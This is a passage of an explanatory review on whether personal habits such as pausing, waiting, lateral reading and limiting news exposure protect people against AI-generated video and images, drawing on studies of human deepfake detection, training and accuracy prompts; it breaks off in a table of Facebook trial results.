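# Individual habits of deliberate friction as a defense against synthetic media

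## What deliberate friction is and what it would have to do

Deliberate friction is a step that a person adds on purpose between seeing something and believing or sharing it. It can be stopping to think about whether the thing is true, waiting, searching for other sources, or making it a rule to see less news. Researchers have tested these habits mostly on false text headlines. People now want them to work against synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. Such media has become cheap to make and can be very convincing. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event.

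On November 18, 2026, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked Riyadh, the Saudi capital, and a fake video that seemed to show the resulting damage to the PIF Tower, a skyscraper there, went viral. Two days later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories pointed out in *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) that the established outlets covering the attack had not carried the clip, and that two online tools rated it as edited or made with AI.

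Someone who saw a ten-second clip of this while scrolling had four options, one of which came before they saw it. They could ask themselves whether the clip was true before reacting. They could wait an hour or a day before sharing it. They could leave the post and find out what other sources said about the clip and where it came from, which is called lateral reading. Or they could have avoided the clip by choosing beforehand to see less news or social media, which is called reduced exposure.

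### Habits, prompts and platform design

Much of the research uses "friction" to mean something a platform builds. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) defines it as behavioral design that makes sharing more cumbersome. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) widens this to design decisions that make an online action take more effort or cut its reach. This covers both obvious friction, like a pop-up, and hidden friction, as when a platform quietly slows the spread of a post, and users can click past only some kinds. In both definitions, someone other than the user creates the friction. *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* (Fazio, 2020) uses the word for pausing to think, and adds that individuals can do this on their own by committing to always pause before they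 share. That commitment counts as deliberate friction because users impose it on themselves, while a platform's pop-up does not.

People often confuse habits, prompts and platform-built friction. A reader who always reads an article before sharing it, without being reminded, has a habit. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) gives the example of a message Twitter tested, which suggested that people open an article before reposting it. That message was a prompt, and people could ignore it. A cap on the number of chats to which anyone can forward a message is platform-built friction, because it slows everybody whatever they are thinking. The categories overlap, since a prompt on a platform is also part of the platform's design, and Garland and colleagues classify reminders about accuracy as "cognitive" friction.

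Deliberate friction works as a personal defense when people stop without being prompted. Researchers who prompt people to stop can learn what happens next, but not whether those people would have stopped on their own in everyday life.

The standard labels tend to obscure whether a person can use a measure without someone else supplying it. *Countering Misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter, 2022) divides countermeasures into system-level ones, such as laws and rules for platforms' algorithms, and individual-level ones. It classes accuracy prompts as individual-level, even though someone else has to send them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024) draws a more useful distinction for this purpose in its toolbox of nine kinds of measure against misinformation. Media-literacy tips and lateral reading build a person's own competence, while accuracy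 prompts, debunking and fact-checking labels need experts, policymakers or platforms to supply them.

The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, acknowledges that system-level measures could be more effective, but sees an advantage in individual-level measures because they rely less on the ability and willingness of technology companies. Only a habit has that advantage in full, because a prompt delivered by a platform will stop if the company loses interest.

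Behavioral scientists distinguish between nudges and boosts. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, without removing options or changing economic incentives much. The standard example is a school cafeteria that puts healthy food early in the line and moves the fries off the eye-level shelves, which can work without the students noticing. A boost teaches a skill that people can use in different settings. Kozyreva and colleagues give the example of a simple rule for health news, to ask for every risk in absolute numbers. A drug that nearly halves the risk of stroke sounds less dramatic once the reader knows the risk falls from 28 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000.

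Self-nudging means changing one's own setting. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, describe people who keep chocolate spread in the fridge so they have to wait for it to soften, or leave their credit card at home while they think about a large purchase. Online equivalents include turning off notifications and replacing a social media home page with a news site. A self-nudger has to know how the setting drives the behavior and what change would break the link. Reijula and Hertwig say their examples are illustrations that nobody has tested empirically.

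Lateral reading is a boost. Turning off news alerts is a self-nudge to reduce exposure, which Kozyreva and colleagues discuss as "deliberate ignorance". Thinking about accuracy is a nudge when a researcher prompts it and closer to a boost when a person has made it a routine. Kozyreva and colleagues favor boosts partly because online environments change fast and others can override or game what a well-meaning designer builds, whereas people keep the skills they learn. They also admit that boosts don't help people who aren't motivated to learn the skill.

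### What studies measure

A habit can succeed on one measure and do nothing on another, so it helps to keep four outcomes apart.

- Belief: how accurate people think an item is, usually on a rating scale.
- Sharing intention: how likely people say they would be to share it. Fazio's scale, for example, has six steps from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely".
- Actual sharing: what people really post. Researchers can seldom check every post for truth, so they may score the trustworthiness of the sources instead.
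- Exposure: what people see at all, whatever they go on to think of it.

People share things they do not believe because the things are funny or flatter their side, and they believe a great deal that they never share. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022), people also share headlines that they would recognize as false if they stopped to think. A fall in the sharing of false items therefore protects people who would otherwise have received them, but it is weak evidence that anyone's beliefs have improved. It does not help the person who saw the Riyadh clip, believed it and told nobody.

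Sharing intention also has a problem as a measure, because survey answers have no real consequences. Fazio cites evidence that the headlines people say they would share are also shared more on Twitter. This supports using intentions to rank headlines, but it does not establish that a given person will do what they said after a given prompt.

The most important measure is discernment, the gap between how often a person believes (or shares) true items and how often they believe (or share) false ones. This gap matters more than the rate for false items alone. Suppose somebody sees ten true posts and ten false ones.

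| | True posts shared | False posts shared | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20 points |
| A habit of sharing less of everything | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20 points |
| A habit that helps tell true from false | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 40 points |

The sharing of false posts has halved in both of the lower rows, so either habit could be reported as having that effect. But the person who shares less of everything is no better than before at telling true from false. When people judge whether items are real, the equivalent is response bias, a general leaning toward answering "real" or "fake" that is separate from the ability to tell them apart. Someone who calls every video fake, for example, will catch every deepfake without being able to tell fake videos from real ones.

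Percentage increases also need care, because a doubling of discernment could mean a rise from 20 points to 40 or from 2 points to 4.

### Five conditions

The argument that these habits protect people rests on five conditions, and each later section tests one or more of them.

1. Something makes the person stop.
2. Stopping lets them use knowledge that separates true from false.
3. Or, where their own knowledge is not enough, an outside check returns good evidence in time.
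4. They keep doing it without reminders.
5. The habit costs them little in true belief.

Knowledge and outside evidence can substitute for each other, but the other requirements have no substitute. Reduced exposure is a special case because a person who never sees the clip doesn't have to stop and judge it. All that matters then is whether the habit lasts and how much of a burden it is.

The habit catches a fake only if the person stops and then reaches the right verdict, so the two rates multiply. As an invented example, suppose a person stops at 30 percent of the fake clips that would otherwise have fooled them, and stopping leads to the right verdict half the time. The habit then catches 15 percent of those fakes. If a researcher prompted every participant and they all stopped, it would catch 50 percent. Studies that prompt participants will therefore tend to overestimate how well the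 habit works without prompting.

Pennycook and Rand's account of attention gives the reason to expect stopping to help. They argue that people can mostly tell true news from false and mostly prefer not to share falsehoods, but often aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share. In their model, a person's dislike of sharing something false is multiplied by an attention term, which is one when the person is considering accuracy and zero when they are not. At zero, even a strong dislike has no effect on the decision. Social media feeds push the term toward zero by mixing news with family photos and cat videos and by showing a count of likes beside each post.

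A rule such as "pause before sharing" has a fixed cue, the share button, but no such cue marks the moment a viewer starts to believe a video. Someone who watches a fake video of a burning tower, believes it and scrolls on never reaches the point where the rule applies. A sense that something looked off might have stopped them, but better video generators remove the flaws that create that sense.

A person who pauses also needs some way to judge what they are seeing. Pennycook and Rand state that attention to accuracy helps only with items that people can readily recognize as true or false. The Riyadh clip was hard to judge because the city had been attacked and a damaged tower was about what anyone would expect to see. Other fakes are easier to spot. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a video of a crowd chanting "Deport" in Gosport,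 England, where real protests had taken place, carried a caption labeling it as AI-generated. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found visual glitches typical of AI in a clip of marchers carrying Union Jacks (*AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online*, 2026). A few seconds of attention might have been enough to identify either fake. But developers fix the flaws that cause glitches, so the case for deliberate friction depends heavily on how accurately people can detect fakes by eye.

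Opinions differ on how far advice about false text applies to deepfakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on Sudan, recommends extending existing measures against disinformation to deepfakes instead of inventing AI-specific ones, because Sudanese media contain few AI deepfakes so far. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves open whether the measures work as well on videos as on headlines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development expects deepfakes to require new strategies.

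Viewers who can't judge a clip from their own knowledge can look elsewhere. Somebody who searched for the Riyadh clip would have found coverage of the attack without the clip in it. That absence is evidence only to the extent that news outlets would have carried the footage had it been real, and in the first hours after an attack they may not have got to it yet. The fact-check came two days after the attack, so relying on it meant waiting. Sometimes the file itself contains evidence. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Madrid Encampment Being Cleaned Up After Spanish Elections* (2026) concerns a clip that was older than the election it supposedly followed and bore the watermark OpenAI adds to AI-generated content. Provenance signals, such as watermarks and signed records like Content Credentials, help only if they survive copying and somebody checks for them.

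Theoretical expectations conflict over how long the effects last. Reijula and Hertwig suggest that reminders people set for themselves can, in theory, establish routines and so become unnecessary. Pennycook and Rand, writing about prompts from outside, see little reason to think that the effect lasts particularly long, because attention is fickle. Both could be right, because a note that someone has taped to their own door and sees every morning differs from a single message from a stranger. Self-nudges have an advantage here because a changed setting stays in place without the person having to remember it. Notifications that a person has switched off, for example, stay off until they switch them on again.

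Advice to "be skeptical" ignores the last condition most often. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that interventions against misinformation fairly often make real news seem less reliable too, though apparently not information that is obviously true. Real footage of a startling event is seldom obviously true. How much this matters depends on the mix of real and fake clips people see. In a feed with 95 real clips and 5 fakes, a habit that makes someone ten percentage points less likely to believe any clip prevents, on average, half a false belief and nine and a half true ones. People who stay off the feed hear about real events late or not at all.

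## How well people can tell by looking

A person who pauses to look at a clip again is relying on being able to see whether it is real or synthetic. Researchers test this ability by showing people a mix of real and synthetic clips and asking which are which. On clips from the general-purpose video generators of 2025 and early 2026, untrained viewers were right between 57 and 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

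### Sensitivity and response criterion

The percentage of clips a viewer judges correctly depends on both their ability to tell real clips from synthetic ones and their bias toward answering "real" or "fake". Signal detection theory, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, separates the two. In its basic model, every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and the strength of that impression follows a bell curve for each kind of clip. Synthetic clips give a stronger impression on average, but the two curves overlap. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a threshold.

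Two rates are enough for the calculation. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic clips that the viewer calls fake. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real clips that the viewer calls fake. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The response criterion, c, measures response bias as the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the peaks. The viewer leans toward "real" when c is positive and toward "fake" when it is negative.

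Someone who flags 84 percent of fakes and 16 percent of real clips has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Someone who flags 90 percent of both catches more fakes, but has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −1.3.

### Accuracy on recent video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, measured both quantities in 973 US adults in November 2025. They used OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney to make videos of ordinary scenes, such as someone preparing avocado toast, and matched each video with real footage of the same subject. Every participant saw nine synthetic and nine real clips, but never both versions of one subject. The clips lasted five to nine seconds and looped without sound. After each one, participants said whether AI or a human had made it, how certain they were, and how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends.

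Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time. They caught 61.5 percent of the synthetic clips and wrongly flagged 36.6 percent of the real ones. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.64 and a c of about 0.03. Xue and colleagues scored each participant separately and then averaged the results, getting 0.66 and 0.024. People therefore had some sensitivity and, as a group, no real leaning toward calling clips real or synthetic. With a d′ of 0.66, about three-quarters of the area under the two curves overlaps.

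The 62.5 percent depends on which clips the researchers chose. They discarded synthetic videos that looked artificial overall, kept some with small physical errors so that difficulty would vary, and removed unsuitable clips after a pilot test. Detection also varied by subject, with participants catching 67 percent of the synthetic health clips but only 54 percent of the environmental ones. Of the three subject groups, the environmental one is closest to the disaster footage that circulates after real events, because its topics included wildfires.

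Older research found lower accuracy. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, put average accuracy at 55.5 percent overall, 57.3 percent for video and 53.2 percent for images. All three margins of error included 50 percent. Its literature search ended in October 2024, before Sora 2 or Veo 3 existed, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The higher scores since then are not evidence that people have improved, because the clips and tasks differ so much between studies.

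People did worse in *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), which used surveys designed to resemble browsing a news feed. Its 1,276 participants judged images, audio and video from older generators and were right 51.2 percent of the time. They recognized 64.6 percent of the authentic items but only 38.8 percent of the synthetic ones, which implies a d′ of about 0.1 and a c of about 0.3, a bias toward answering "real". They mistook real items for fakes about as often as the participants of Xue and colleagues did, but caught far fewer of the fakes (39 percent, compared with 62). Perhaps the public has come to expect AI video since then, or perhaps fakes are easier to spot when people have only a looping clip to look at and nothing else to think about. If the task explains the difference, people probably catch fewer than 62 percent of fakes in a real feed.

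Sound helps people slightly in telling real videos from fake ones. When Cooke and colleagues showed the same 30 videos with and without audio, accuracy was 55.9 percent with sound and 50.7 percent without. Tests that use muted clips, such as the one by Xue and colleagues, may therefore slightly understate viewers' accuracy.

The way a fake is made matters more. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had 87 people judge 36 silent clips, which they could replay freely. Overall accuracy was 60 percent. Participants caught 79 percent of the clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also flagged about 36 percent of the real clips, so they barely distinguished the Veo 3 clips from real ones (d′ of about 0.2). Each technique used a different generator and contributed six clips, so the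 gap could be due to the tool, the technique or the particular clips. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers were biased toward suspecting AI, but their averages don't support this, since participants answered "AI" for slightly under half of the clips and half were AI-generated. Participants did mistake real nature footage for AI more than half the time.

Runway, which sells video generators, reported lower accuracy in *The Turing Reel* in January 2026. In its test of the Gen-4.5 model, 1,043 people each judged 20 five-second clips and were right 57.1 percent of the time. On animals and architecture they scored 45 to 47 percent, worse than guessing. Runway has an interest in its videos looking real, but it generated each clip only once, whereas some academic researchers picked their best attempts. Its headline claim, that over 90 percent of people could not reliably tell the difference,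 goes too far because participants had to get at least 15 of 20 right to count as reliable. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time on average would do that in only about one test in four.

People do better with face swaps, in which software puts one person's face onto another's body. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found that people averaged 74 percent accuracy on a standard set of such videos and 78 percent on home recordings altered with publicly available tools. In a study by the psychologist Natalie Ebner and colleagues, reported in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, people were right 63 percent of the time about videos of a person talking but did no better than chance on still photographs of faces. Two detection algorithms were right about 97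 and 79 percent of the photographs but did roughly no better than chance on the videos.

*Real or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that 36 observers reliably identified AI-generated clips in a two-interval forced-choice task, where they saw two clips in succession and picked the synthetic one. Comparing two clips is easier than judging one. In theory, a viewer with a d′ of 0.66 would be right 68 percent of the time with such pairs and 63 percent with single clips. Someone scrolling through a feed seldom has a real version of the same scene for comparison.

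### Looking harder

The evidence that pausing to look longer improves accuracy is weak. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants could replay clips as often as they liked and still missed most of those made with Veo 3.

In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them real and half generated by Veo 3.1. When told to detect AI, participants were right 66.4 percent of the time. Those who mistook a synthetic clip for real had looked at more points in it than those who recognized it as synthetic. In one synthetic clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly changed from green to brown. Participants who thought the clip was real had mostly been looking somewhere other than the tennis ball.

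Looking longer doesn't necessarily cause mistakes, since a viewer who spots the error can stop searching, while one who doesn't will keep scanning. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, also found that slower decisions about edited photographs were slightly less accurate, but they point out that people may have spent longer on the harder images. Both results suggest that extra effort is of limited use to someone who doesn't know where the flaw is.

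### What a "fake" verdict is worth in a feed

In most of these tests half the clips were synthetic. In a feed the share may be much smaller, and this changes what a verdict is worth. Suppose that someone sees 1,000 videos, of which 50 are synthetic. The 5 percent share is an assumption for the sake of the example. If this person judges as well as the average participant of Xue and colleagues, the results look like this:

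| | Viewer says "AI" | Viewer says "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic videos | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Real videos | 347 | 603 | 950 |
| Total | 378 | 622 | 1,000 |

Only 31 of the 378 flags are right, so a video flagged as AI has about an 8 percent chance of being synthetic. That chance was 5 percent before the viewer looked, and it falls to 3 percent if the viewer judges the video real. At these rates, synthetic videos would have to make up more than 37 percent of the feed for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

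Becoming more suspicious doesn't help, because it lowers the threshold for flagging a video without improving sensitivity. With a d′ of 0.66, a viewer who wants to catch 80 percent of the fakes has to flag about 57 percent of the real videos too, and 7 percent of the flags are right. A cautious viewer who flags only 5 percent of real videos will catch about 8 of the 50 fakes, and about one flag in seven will be right. People may well behave more like this cautious viewer in everyday life, when nobody has told them to look for AI. Even with a d′ of 2, three times the average Xue and colleagues measured, only about one flag in five would be right if the threshold were in the middle.

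People who examine only clips that already seem doubtful for another reason, such as an unfamiliar account, will be right more often when they flag a clip as fake, because more of the clips they examine will be fake. If half of them were, about 63 percent of the flags would be right. Much of the benefit would come from the reason for stopping to look, and inspecting the clip would add a little.

### Certainty and sharing

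Some people look twice only when they feel unsure, which is unreliable because people on average don't tend to feel unsure when they are wrong. Xue and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by score. The lowest group was right 45 percent of the time and the highest 82 percent, yet their average certainty was almost the same, at 62 and 67 percent.

Xue and colleagues distinguish three forms of overconfidence. Overestimation means expecting a higher score than one gets. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among other people. Overprecision means being more certain of individual judgments than one's accuracy warrants. Participants ranked themselves almost 13 percentile points too high on average. Average overestimation and overprecision were close to zero, but only because weak performers' overconfidence canceled out strong performers' underconfidence.

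Of the three forms, overprecision had the clearest link to sharing. Participants whose overprecision was one standard deviation higher rated their willingness to share 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for the other two forms and for traits such as age and AI use. Greater excess certainty went with more willingness to share clips they judged human-made, but less willingness to share clips they judged synthetic. A person who is wrongly sure that a fake is real is thus the most inclined to share it and the least likely to feel any need to stop. These are correlations, though. Participants gave their verdict, certainty and sharing intention for each clip together, and having to judge the source may have made it weigh more in the decision to share than it normally would.

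Knowing about AI helps only partly. In the study by Xue and colleagues, people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more accurate, but they also overrated themselves more. Cooke and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between people who called themselves unfamiliar with synthetic media and those who said they were highly familiar with it.

Other people's judgments can correct some confident errors. Individuals in the study by Postiglione and colleagues were badly and confidently wrong in 17 to 19 percent of their judgments. When the researchers combined an average of about six ratings per video, accuracy rose to between 89 and 93 percent and confident errors fell to 2 percent or less. This works because different people make different mistakes. It doesn't help when a clip fools nearly everyone, and it will work less well among friends who have all read the same comments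 under a post.

### Training people to spot flaws

Training could raise sensitivity, or it could simply make people say "fake" more often. Only the results for real items can show which.

The broadest comparison is by Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, who recruited 1,200 US adults and analyzed 1,112 of them. They tested still images, so the results may not carry over to video. A control group got no training, and five other groups each got one of the following:

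- written tips about common flaws, such as merged fingers, glossy skin, unreadable text and wrong shadows
- the same tips with an example image for each
- a game in which players clicked on the flaw, against a timer and for points
- ten practice images, with feedback after each answer
- a paragraph on how image generators work

Participants then judged 15 new images. In this first study, only the two sets of tips reliably helped people catch more fakes. Geissler and colleagues later preregistered their hypotheses and repeated the experiment with a smaller sample.

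| Percent correct | Fakes, first study | Real images, first study | Fakes, replication | Real images, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 83.3 |
| Written tips | 68.8 | 83.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| Tips with examples | 74.3 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 83.1 |

In the first study, people given tips with examples caught 13 percentage points more of the fakes but did four points worse on real images, so discernment rose by nine points. The group averages imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.5, while the threshold for saying "fake" (c) fell from 0.35 to 0.09. If only the threshold had changed, the group would still have caught 67 percent of the fakes. A little under half of the 13-point gain therefore came from a greater readiness to say "fake".

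Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training did not make people more skeptical of real images. Their test of this was inconclusive in the first study, where the data are compatible with a drop of up to nine points in accuracy on real images for the tips with examples. In the replication, the same tips did not reduce that accuracy, but the written tips reduced it by more than five points. The game reduced it by more than eight points, although it improved detection.

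Two weeks later the advantage had shrunk, though some of it probably remained. People who had seen tips with examples caught 4.9 points more of the fakes than the control group in the first study, a gap small enough to be chance, and 8.6 points more in the replication, which was statistically significant.

Tips about AI images help people tell true headlines from false ones more than general tips about misinformation do. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) compared the two kinds of tips with each other and with no tips. Both kinds also reduced belief in real headlines, by similar amounts. People can become more doubtful even without tips. In an experiment with 100 people, *seeing is not believing*, those who had watched clearly disclosed AI videos became more doubtful about the human-made videos that followed.

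One training course mainly improved accuracy on real images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts in 2024, before and after a 30-minute session in which an expert took them through patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 percent, and accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. The sample was small, so the margins are wide, from 2.7 to 15.4 points overall and from 0.7 to 27.7 on real images. The analysts were also professionals taught in person by an instructor, which is quite different from reading tips on a phone.

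Fewer false alarms would help a lot in a feed where most videos are real. If the rate at which the viewer in the example above wrongly flags real videos fell by 14 percentage points, the share of correct flags would rise from 8 to nearly 13 percent. If the viewer's rate of catching fakes rose by 13 points instead, that share would rise only to about 10 percent. Both figures assume that gains on images would carry over to video. Lessons that contain only fakes and their flaws omit the practice that would help most here, recognizing the odd-looking things that real cameras record.

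### Whether the skill lasts

Cooke and colleagues expect any benefit from teaching people what to look for to be short-lived as generators improve. The training materials used by Geissler and colleagues support this. Most of the example images were made with DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, and some test images came from the same model. The results show that people can learn the flaws of one period's images and spot them in others from the same period. Advice about checking fingers also doesn't help with fakes that show no people, such as a video of a damaged building.

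Generated videos still have flaws. Veo 3.1 produced a tennis ball that changed color, and in another clip one stick turned into two. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy was 70.8 percent on clips of physics demonstrations and 62.0 percent on professional stock footage. Checking whether objects behave as they should may stay useful for longer than checking for smooth skin. Geissler and colleagues note that new tips can replace old ones as new errors appear. Someone relying on personal habits would have to keep finding and learning these tips, and would not know when the old ones had stopped working.

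Feedback might stay useful longer than tips, since it doesn't depend on anyone writing a correct list of flaws. Hoq and colleagues told some participants when they had misjudged an image, and this group got 22.1 of 32 right, against 18.0 in the control group. Adding short lessons on editing techniques made no further difference. But the images were Photoshop edits, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement lasted. In Geissler and colleagues' study, the ten practice rounds had no effect on accuracy. Practice on today's fakes could also go out of date, as tips do, and people seldom find out whether they were right outside an experiment.

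Calibration, or knowing how often one's own judgments are wrong, is more likely to stay useful because it doesn't rely on any particular flaw in synthetic media. If generators improve, the fact that something looks real will be even weaker evidence that it is. Xue and colleagues propose testing feedback on overconfidence, and cite earlier research in which feedback on performance lowered people's confidence without making them more accurate. Lower confidence could still help people who respond to doubt by looking for outside evidence, but these studies didn't test whether people do that. Feedback also doesn't always lower confidence. After ten practice rounds in the study by Geissler and colleagues, participants were no better at spotting fakes, and their average confidence was 74 out of 100, compared with 68 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

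## Reminders to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt briefly reminds people to consider whether content is true before they decide what to share. It relies on people already being able to recognize much false content and needing only to apply what they know, so it does not teach them to spot fakes. In surveys, prompts make people about 10 percent less willing to share false headlines. In trials on Facebook and Twitter, they cut the sharing of misinformation by roughly 3 to 6 percent among people who had recently shared some, and the effect probably faded soon after each reminder. There is much less evidence on synthetic media, and there are good reasons to expect prompts to be less effective there.

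### The inattention account

*Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) found that whether a headline was true greatly affected how accurate people thought it was, but had little effect on whether they would share it. Under Pennycook and Rand's inattention account, this gap arises because people often aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share, so a reminder should get them to use what they already know.

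Besides inattention, people may share a false headline out of confusion, because they believe it, or out of preference, because they know it is false and want to share it anyway. According to 1Cademy's *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, a summary of the paper on an educational site, inattention accounted for 51 percent of the sharing of false headlines, confusion for 33 percent and preference for 16 percent. A reminder addresses only inattention. The split depends on the headlines used. If most people took the fakes for real, confusion would account for more of the sharing and a reminder would prevent less of it.

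The broadest test of the account is by Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*. They showed each of 34,286 people ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. One group rated how accurate the headlines were, and another rated how likely they would be to share them. In all 16 countries, people separated true from false more sharply when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share, although a large majority said accuracy was very or extremely important to them when sharing.

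A third group rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline before the sharing task. On average, this prompt made their sharing more discerning, mainly by making them less willing to share false headlines. The effect varied a lot between countries and tended to be larger where the gap between judging and sharing was wider (a correlation of 0.76). The prompt also tended to reduce sharing more for headlines that the group judging accuracy had rated as less accurate (a correlation of 0.91).

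Arechar and colleagues infer two limits on accuracy prompts from these patterns. A prompt helps only if people are less discerning when they decide what to share than when they judge accuracy, and only if they can tell whether a claim is true when they do judge it. Convincing synthetic media makes the second condition harder to meet.

### What prompts look like and what they do in surveys

In the most common version of the reminder, participants rate the accuracy of a single headline that has nothing to do with the ones they see later. In other versions, they are asked how important it is to share only accurate news, or are told that most other respondents think it is very important. Some researchers use a 30-second video or a few basic tips on digital literacy. None of these reminders indicates whether a particular headline is true, so platforms could use them without deciding what is true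 and before any fact-checker has seen a post.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments of this kind that their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in the United States. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 (least willing to share) to 1 (most willing).

| Average willingness to share | No prompt | After a prompt |
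|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| Gap (discernment) | 0.055 | 0.095 |

Willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10 percent, while the small rise for true headlines could be due to chance. So in these experiments prompts met the condition that a habit should sacrifice little true information. Pennycook and Rand put the increase in discernment at 72 percent, which looks large only because the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was so small to begin with. After a prompt, people were still about three-quarters as willing to share a false headline as a true one. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) reported that a prompt nearly tripled discernment in one of the 20 experiments, but that increase also started from a small gap.

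The pooled analysis included every relevant experiment, whatever its result, and 11 of the 20 were unpublished. This removes the worry that researchers publish only their successes. But a single research group ran all 20. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, calls the overall effect small and notes that it did not occur in every study.

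More prompting seems to work better. Rating one headline reduced willingness to share false news by 8 percent, while combining that rating with further ratings or other prompts reduced it by 16.5 percent, though these figures come from different sets of experiments. The effect was somewhat larger for the first four headlines than for the rest, but it did not fade significantly over a session of 20 to 30 headlines.

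Eight of the surveys included attention checks, and prompts had no significant effect on the third of participants who failed most of them. The researchers measured attentiveness after giving the prompt, so this comparison is less reliable than a randomized one. Still, the result fits the idea that people have to notice a reminder for it to work, and someone scrolling on a phone may pay less attention than a paid survey participant.

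Most of these surveys presented news headlines one at a time, unlike a real feed. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* describes a more realistic test, in which 1,524 Americans scrolled through a simulated feed, made up mostly of posts that were not news, and could share or like each post. A prompt reduced the sharing of false news by 8.8 percent but had no detectable effect on likes or on the sharing of social posts. The lack of effect on social posts is reassuring for platforms that worry about losing activity, but it could be a problem with synthetic media, since many AI videos look more like social posts than news.

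Researchers have also disagreed about whether prompts work for US Republicans. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports a joint test by the two sides. They combined 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analyzed the data in 70 ways, so that no single choice of method could decide the outcome. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. The effect differed significantly in size by party in half of the analyses, and for the single-headline rating it was stronger among Democrats.

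*Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions, including accuracy nudges, literacy tips and debunking, among 33,233 US participants in the same setting, using true, false and misleading headlines. A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment, both in what people believed and in what they were willing to share. Drawing attention to accuracy is therefore one of several ways to improve what people share, but the result does not show that it is the best one.

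### Trials on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two sets of trials that measured what people actually posted, not what they said they would share. Both sets delivered the prompts as advertisements and randomly assigned users to see them or not.

A team at Meta ran the Facebook trial in the United States in January and February 2023, with 33 million users. Over three weeks, people in the treatment group received an average of 3.2 accuracy prompts each in place of ads. Some people got tips for thinking critically before sharing. Others got a nine-second video that encouraged them to "check for accuracy", or an ad picked at random from a small set. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's classifier had flagged it.

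An academic team ran four experiments on Twitter between October 2021 and April 2022. They sent people about three ads a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 videos so that users would not learn to ignore them. Three of the experiments covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content. The team counted the links to low-quality news sites that these people retweeted or, in a largely Canadian group, the hashtags connected with an anti-vaccination protest. Both measures are rough, because a poor site can publish a true story and a protest hashtag is not a false claim.

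| Who | Period | Effect on misinformation sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, all users | Hour after the first ad | 1.8% fewer sharers |
| Facebook, recent sharers of misinformation | Hour after the first ad | 2.6% fewer sharers |
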